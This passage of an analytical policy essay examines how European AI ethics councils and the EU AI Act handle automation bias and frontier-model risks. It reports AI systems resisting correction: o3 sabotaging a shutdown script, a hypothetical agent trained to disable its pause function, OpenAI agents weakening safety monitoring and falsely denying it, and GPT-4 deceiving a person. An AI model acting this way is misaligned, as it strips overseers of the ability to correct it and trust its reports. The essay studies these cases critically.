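Article 14 permits the better of these designs but does not require it. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch between the provider, which must enable awareness of automation bias, and the deployer, which controls the workload, working conditions and time pressure that help cause it. They think one can read the Act as placing a similar duty on deployers, though it does not do so explicitly. The trained doctors also showed that people can be aware of automation bias and still succumb to it.

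Enforcement will be difficult too. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased result would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at time stamps, for example. If an employee approved 300 refusals at intervals of eight seconds, that would be fairly good evidence of automation bias. The two lawyers suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They also point to a gap in the Act. A provider can classify some systems as not high-risk, and therefore not subject to Article 14, on the grounds that they only support a human assessment, even though automation bias may turn that support into the real decision.

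### Why some advice became law

Advice was most successful when the government that commissioned it also drafted the law. Germany's transport ministry appointed the commission on automated driving and later prepared the bill that adopted part of its code. The Danish government appointed the expert group that proposed the reporting duty parliament enacted. Germany's Data Ethics Commission also had a government mandate, but its main proposal was for an EU regulation, which another institution would draft and 27 governments and a parliament would negotiate. Its proposal for a national centre of competence, which Germany could adopt on its own, was more clearly successful.

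Advice was also more likely to become law if lawmakers could put it into a bill with little further work. The driving commission supplied a list of personal characteristics, and the Danish group proposed a duty that companies could meet in their existing reports. The German Ethics Council mostly offered ways of thinking about a problem, as the President of the Bundestag had asked, so it would be unfair to call the lack of statutes a failure.

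Timing only partly explains which ideas became law. The opinions of 2023 came too late to shape the basic structure of the AI Act. The French pilot committee published during the negotiations, and its recommendation closest to the Act, on watermarks, concerns a provision whose wording was still open. But the Data Ethics Commission published early, and lawmakers still left out its most distinctive ideas.

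The cost of each proposal to companies fits the pattern better. The German driving law restricted how cars may treat accident victims, but it also allowed manufacturers to run driverless vehicles. A Danish company can meet its duty by writing one sentence, and large AI developers had promised watermarks before the EU required them. The proposals that would have cost companies most, including live interfaces for regulators and high-risk status for every commercial foundation model, did badly. Ruschemeier and Bareis describe aggressive lobbying by large technology companies in the final phase of the AI Act. Industry pressure is therefore a plausible cause, but their account does not show which recommendations lobbyists defeated.

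With so few cases, it is hard to separate these explanations, because narrow and easily drafted proposals also tend to cost little. The British case suggests that business is not the only obstacle. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked for a mandatory duty on public bodies, which would have cost private companies little. The government avoided binding itself by statute and adopted the duty as a policy that ministers can change.

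### The charge of ethics washing

Critics suspect that governments and companies appoint ethics bodies to look responsible while they put off regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the High-Level Expert Group, made this charge in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019, calling the group's guidelines a case of "ethics washing". He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Members from industry objected, and the published guidelines listed critical concerns instead.

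Among the national cases, Singapore best fits the charge that governments use ethics councils to delay legislation. Most members of its advisory council worked for companies, the government wanted the council to support an AI industry, and the frameworks are still voluntary eight years later. But there is no sign that Singapore planned to pass a law that the council could have delayed. In Britain, the government promised to make its Centre independent by statute, withdrew the promise and eventually closed the advisory board. This looks more like a loss of interest in ethical advice than an attempt to use it to delay legislation.

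The German cases count against the charge that ethics bodies shield industry from regulation. The Data Ethics Commission insisted that ethics cannot replace legislation and proposed stricter checks than the EU later adopted. Industry associations attacked its opinion on the day it came out, which they would be unlikely to do if it were protecting them. Lawmakers also did not wait for advice on cars before legislating, since the amendment allowing Level 3 driving took effect one day after the ethics commission on automated driving published its rules.

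Even Metzinger's example turned out better than he predicted. Two months after his article, the same expert group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act now bans social scoring by companies as well as by the state. Autonomous weapons remain outside the Act. The clearest delay in any of these cases is to the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, and no ethics body had asked for it.

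## What the bodies said about the risks of frontier models

Most of the advice that ethics bodies have given on AI concerns software that helps to decide about individuals, such as loan applicants or people claiming benefits. Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, could also harm large numbers of people who never use them. Four such risks allow a comparison of what the bodies wrote:

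- Help with biological or chemical weapons: a model supplies the knowledge or practical advice that someone without specialist training lacks.
- Cyberattacks: a model finds and exploits flaws in software, or enables unskilled attackers to do so.
- Loss of human control: a system continues on a course that people want to stop, and gets around their attempts to correct it or switch it off.
- AI that speeds up AI research: models do so much of the work on their successors that capabilities grow faster than people can test them or pass laws.

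Faster AI research does no damage by itself, but it leaves less time to deal with everything else on the list.

### The German and French opinions

The German Ethics Council published its opinion on humans and machines in March 2023. France's pilot committee on digital ethics, the CNPEN, adopted its opinion on generative AI that June.

| Risk | Deutscher Ethikrat | CNPEN |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Mentioned: terrorist misuse of technology in general | Mentioned: a comparison with risky research in biology |
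| Cyberattacks | Discussed as a threat to infrastructure, not as something AI could carry out | Absent as a harm |
| Loss of control | Discussed as growing dependence, not as resistance by a system | Unpredictable behaviour discussed, loss of control absent |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Mentioned in a footnote | Absent |

Both bodies came close to discussing biological weapons. The Deutscher Ethikrat explained that "dual use" originally referred to technology with both civilian and military uses, and now also covers research that criminals or terrorists could use against society. It cited its own 2014 opinion on biosecurity, but the example of misuse it gave was a Covid contact-tracing app that Singapore's police also used in investigations.

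The CNPEN borrowed the concept of dual-use research of concern from biology and thought that several recommendations by France's advisory council on biosecurity would suit generative AI. The misuse it had in mind was mainly disinformation. The CNPEN also listed drug development with the help of protein folding as a benefit, and the German Ethics Council listed predicting how a virus might spread, but neither considered the corresponding danger.

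The Deutscher Ethikrat in Germany discussed AI as a possible target of cyberattacks but did not consider that AI might carry them out. Electricity grids and other networks now depend on the internet, which joins them into what the council called a "mega-infrastructure". A single attack or technical failure can spread much further than it could when the networks were separate. If opaque AI systems help to run these networks, errors and attacks also become harder to detect and prove. In the French opinion, cybersecurity appears mostly as a reason companies give for keeping technical details secret, although the committee knew that the models could write computer code.

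The German council described loss of control as a slow process in which people organise their lives around a system that usually works, stop questioning it and eventually cannot switch to another. The system does not resist human control in this account. The CNPEN focused more on new and still unknown kinds of behaviour, which it expected to emerge as people used large models more, and it worried about the consequences in critical applications. It also recommended testing models for dangerous outputs before release, though the example it gave was hate speech.

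The German opinion mentions AI that improves AI only in a footnote, which explains the "singularity" as a possible point after which AI surpasses people in every respect and continues to develop itself uncontrolled. The main text says that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence will not be discussed further. The French committee discussed models that learn from other models' output and simulated users that replace human testers. It wanted developers to study both practices openly because they might make models behave badly. It did not consider that these practices might speed up progress, and it doubted that ever larger models would necessarily perform better.

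### What the authors could have known

The German council published its opinion in March 2023, when ChatGPT was less than four months old and no model could break into a well-defended network, so it can hardly be blamed for not foreseeing AI hackers. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, which described tests for several of these risks, had come out only six days earlier.

The omission is harder to excuse for biological and chemical weapons. A year earlier, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) had described how researchers changed drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. This was a specialised program, not a chatbot, and the researchers made none of the substances. But a council that had already written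 an opinion on biosecurity was well placed to ask what such software might mean for it.

The council also knew about the debate on loss of control, since it defined the singularity in order to set it aside. It gave less attention to future systems partly because it thought generally intelligent behaviour was still far off and would also require a humanoid robot. A physical body may well matter for general intelligence as the council understood it, but a model can write malicious code or explain how to grow a pathogen without one.

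The French committee had more evidence available. Its captcha example, in which GPT-4 deceived a person, comes from OpenAI's report. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had been testing whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found that the version it tested could not do so effectively. The committee discussed the captcha as a case of people seeing intentions in a machine, but left out the question the test was meant to answer. OpenAI's report also covered weapons and cyberattacks.

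The committee explained its reserve by writing that companies that talk about human-level or superhuman AI feed both hopes and fears and strengthen their own position in debates about regulation. This suspicion was reasonable in 2023, when the heads of the leading companies were warning of extinction while releasing new products. But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motive is not evidence about the risk.

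The CNPEN also relied on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought technology posed an ethical problem because people's power to act grows faster than their ability to foresee the consequences. Jonas concluded that when the stakes are high enough, people should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. Applying this principle would have required the committee to examine catastrophic risks before anyone could prove them, but it told developers to restrict their models in proportion to proven risks.

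### Opinions since 2023

The main opinions from these countries in 2025 and 2026 were about subjects other than the risks of frontier models. The German council wrote about children and social media, and the two French committees wrote about neurotechnology. Denmark's Data Ethics Council wrote about errors in public authorities' use of generative AI and about algorithmic bias. These were sensible choices for bodies that answer politicians' questions, but by then AI companies themselves were publishing test results on weapons and cyberattacks, so the councils and committees could no longer cite a lack of evidence.

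Some other European councils, including Austria's Bioethics Commission, Italy's National Bioethics Committee and Sweden's National Council on Medical Ethics, have narrower remits and advise mainly on medicine and biology. Biological weapons are fairly close to their field, but cyberattacks and the speed of AI research are far from it. The Netherlands has no close equivalent of the German council. Its Rathenau Institute, which informs parliament about technology, is a research institute and can investigate technical questions itself.

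### Harm without intention

The German council, the Deutscher Ethikrat, based its account of responsibility on the premise that machines have no intentions and therefore do not act. In the full opinion, it wrote more cautiously that if one assumes machines have no intentions, one cannot attribute actions to them in the narrow sense. It recorded in a footnote that its members disagreed about a related claim, that AI systems only simulate understanding. Some may have taken this to be true in principle, and others only of current systems and those of the foreseeable future. Buyx and colleagues did not convey this disagreement when they gave the press a flat "no".

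AI systems could be dangerous even if they have no intentions, as floods and viruses are. A system can also resist correction without intending to, because of how developers train it. The council itself described the relevant method, reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm receives a reward for steps towards a goal, and a step in the wrong direction can be worthwhile if it is part of a strategy that earns more reward later.

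Suppose a company trains an agent to process orders and rewards it with one point per order. On a normal day it processes 100. On one day in five, an operator pauses it at noon and it processes only 50, so its average score is 90. Disabling the pause function would take the agent as long as processing two orders, but it would then score 98 every day. Training that favours higher scores will favour disabling the pause function if the agent ever tries it, even if the agent has no fear of being switched off and no concept of itself.

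*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argues that systems with a wide range of goals will tend to protect themselves unless their designers prevent it, because many goals are easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more resources. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research tested this with OpenAI's o3 model. The model had to solve simple maths problems and learned that a script would shut the computer down before it finished. In seven of 100 runs, it sabotaged the script despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

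Words like "resist" and "sabotage" can be understood without assuming an intention. The Deutscher Ethikrat similarly wrote that software "searches" for patterns, and explained in a footnote that this is an established way of speaking which does not attribute a mind to the software.

The council defined strong AI by mental states rather than performance, and this influenced what it looked for. Under that definition, a system that could take down a power grid but had no mental states would be "broad AI", in the same category as a chatbot that writes letters. The council's categories therefore did not account for the possibility that a system might become much more dangerous simply by becoming more capable.

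### The council's possible reply

According to the German Ethics Council, machines strongly influence what people can do "even if they are not acting themselves", and the council never claimed that only intentional acts cause harm. The full text gives examples from existing law. Two companies' pricing programs may keep prices high by reacting to each other, although no person has agreed to fix them. German law also limits automated trading, partly to prevent computers from causing a financial crash. In both cases the law addresses the harm regardless of any intent in the software.

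The premise also keeps responsibility with people. The council said this includes negligence, so people answer for results they did not intend but could have foreseen. A developer who trains the order-processing agent could foresee that it might learn to avoid pauses, because researchers have described the problem for years. The developer could also remove the incentive by giving the agent its usual 50 points for every afternoon it spends paused. The agent would then score 100 if it left the pause function alone and 98 if it disabled the function.

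Several recommendations would apply to frontier models with little change. The council wanted developers to consider possible misuse from the start of planning, especially for technologies with a wide reach. It asked for alternatives to any system that society depends on, and for plans for handling digital blackouts. It also demanded that AI not come "at the expense of effective options to control it".

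The Deutscher Ethikrat's most useful idea for assessing frontier models is that whoever uses a system nobody fully understands must justify doing so, for example by showing that the possible harm is small or that the benefits outweigh the disadvantages. The council did not demand full transparency, because people can control a system and take responsibility for it without knowing every detail of how it works. Software that detects cancer more accurately than other methods could pass this test. A company releasing a frontier model could hardly argue that the possible harm is small, so it would have to show that the benefits are large enough. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as many people who worry about these models want.

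The reply is good but incomplete. The council demands a responsible person at the end of every technical process. This works for a loan refusal, which can wait until someone has read it. It works less well for an agent that takes thousands of steps in an hour, and it fails if the agent has switched off the monitoring that the person relies on. The council's advice allows for a system that may be opaque or faulty, but not for one that may interfere with the checks on it. Negligence rules are also limited, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

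The council also suggested open-source software as a way of checking technologies that citizens cannot avoid. This is sensible for a program that calculates benefits, but anyone who downloads a frontier model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The French committee at least recognised that open release involves a dilemma, though it favoured openness.

### The AI Act's rules on systemic risk

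The EU's binding rules on these risks are in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk.

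For many language models, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. Doubling the text raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over. This count is easy to check before anyone has tested the model, but it is a crude guide to danger because better methods can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations.

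Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

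Recital 110 of the Act lists all four of the risks that the ethics bodies mostly left out: lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". That last phrase is unusual, and it also appears in the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023. The code describes the weapons and cyberattack risks in very similar words too, and the recital refers to "international approaches". The drafters evidently took their list from diplomacy between governments, so a national ethics council is unlikely to have been the source.

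The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and published on 10 July 2025. Many of the experts were academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a thousand companies, other organisations and researchers took part in the consultations. The chapter on safety and security requires companies to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include faster AI research, and manipulation is the only one of the four risks that the ethics bodies had discussed at length.

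The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must find another way to show that it meets them.

### The position paper of November 2023

These rules nearly failed in November 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing the binding duties for foundation models that the European Parliament was demanding. Reuters reported on 18 November that the three governments supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where its limits are. There would be no penalties at first, although the governments were willing to consider some later if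 companies repeatedly broke the codes.

Their main argument was that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A model that is harmless in a translation app may be dangerous in a hospital, and the hospital's supplier knows more about the setting than the model's developer does. They also feared that untested rules would hold back European companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies building such models, lobbied against the rules.

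The argument works for many ordinary risks but not for the ones on this list. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, it can do so in any product built on it that lets people type questions. Only the developer can deal with such a risk at its source, because the company that built the translation app usually cannot retrain the model or test it for knowledge of chemical weapons, and may not be allowed to see how the developer did either.

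There is no sign that the three governments consulted their ethics bodies. The German council had published nothing on foundation models beyond its March opinion, which recommended no particular rules for them. The French government already had advice from the CNPEN, which had asked for high-risk status for these models in an opinion requested by the digital minister. Less than five months later, the government took the opposite position.

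The negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December. The Act contains binding duties and fines, as Parliament wanted, but the duties on systemic risk apply only to the most capable models. A code of practice, which the three governments had wanted, fills in the details.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Models can now do much of what the 2023 opinions did not cover. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was 168 dollars. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company would probably be harder to attack, but at that price an attacker could afford many attempts.

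The evidence on biology is more mixed. Anthropic treats its Claude Opus 5.5 model as able to give significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. In November, it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the company's threshold for new types. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 beginners attempted tasks in a real laboratory. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the core tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and beginners can fail at laboratory work even when their written instructions are good.

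AI is also speeding up AI research. The evaluation organisation METR examined internal data from Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of this speedup to AI's help with the research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold for this risk in its own safety policy.

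Supervision is getting harder. The UK institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, which supervisors had been reading for signs of trouble. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. The company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfactory explanation. Its staff had to find out what had happened from another source, even though the German council would not call the denial a lie, because the agent intended nothing.

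### Ethics councils or technical institutes

There is a practical case for leaving these risks to technical institutes. Whether a model can break into a network is a factual question, and an ethics council has no means of testing it. Some test results are also too dangerous to publish, so a council that must publish its opinions is badly placed to discuss, for example, at which step a model most helps someone make a pathogen.

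Another reason is that councils work more slowly than models change. The German council needed almost two and a half years for its opinion on humans and machines. In April 2026 a model beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten its hardest test network. A council that began a detailed study of models' capabilities that April would have been describing outdated models long before it finished.

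The case for the councils is that they can address questions that measurements cannot settle. Suppose an institute estimates that releasing a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in 10,000, or ten expected deaths a year, and that the model would save 200 lives a year in hospitals. Release would save more lives than it would be expected to take, but the people who would die in an attack may not be the ones who benefit, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. The ethics commission on automated driving accepted programming that reduces the total number of victims only if it lowers the risk for everyone, a condition that this model might not meet.

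The estimate is also very uncertain. If the true increase is one in 400, the expected deaths rise to 250 and the calculation supports the opposite conclusion. Testers may be unable to tell which figure is right, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable and who must prove what. Under the EU's code of practice, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's supervision, although they have an obvious interest in the result. A technical institute has no special authority to make this decision either.

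Biology offers a precedent for involving ethics councils. The German council's 2014 opinion on biosecurity dealt with experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The council left the science to virologists and proposed a legal definition of research of concern and a commission that scientists would have to consult before starting such research. In a similar opinion on frontier models, a council could say who should decide on a release, what the developer has to show first, and which risks no expected benefit can justify.

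If people disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, more testing will help and a council has little to add. But the question is at least partly ethical if they would still disagree after seeing the same test results, and leaving it to an institute then means that officials or companies settle the ethical part without saying so. The hospital example suggests that at least some of the disagreement is of this kind.

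A council would still have to use an institute's measurements and work faster than the German council did in 2023. The German council's ad hoc opinion on children and social media took about eight months, roughly as long as models took to get from the British institute's weakly defended network to its hardest one. Even a fast opinion would therefore need to set principles for models that did not exist when the council began writing.
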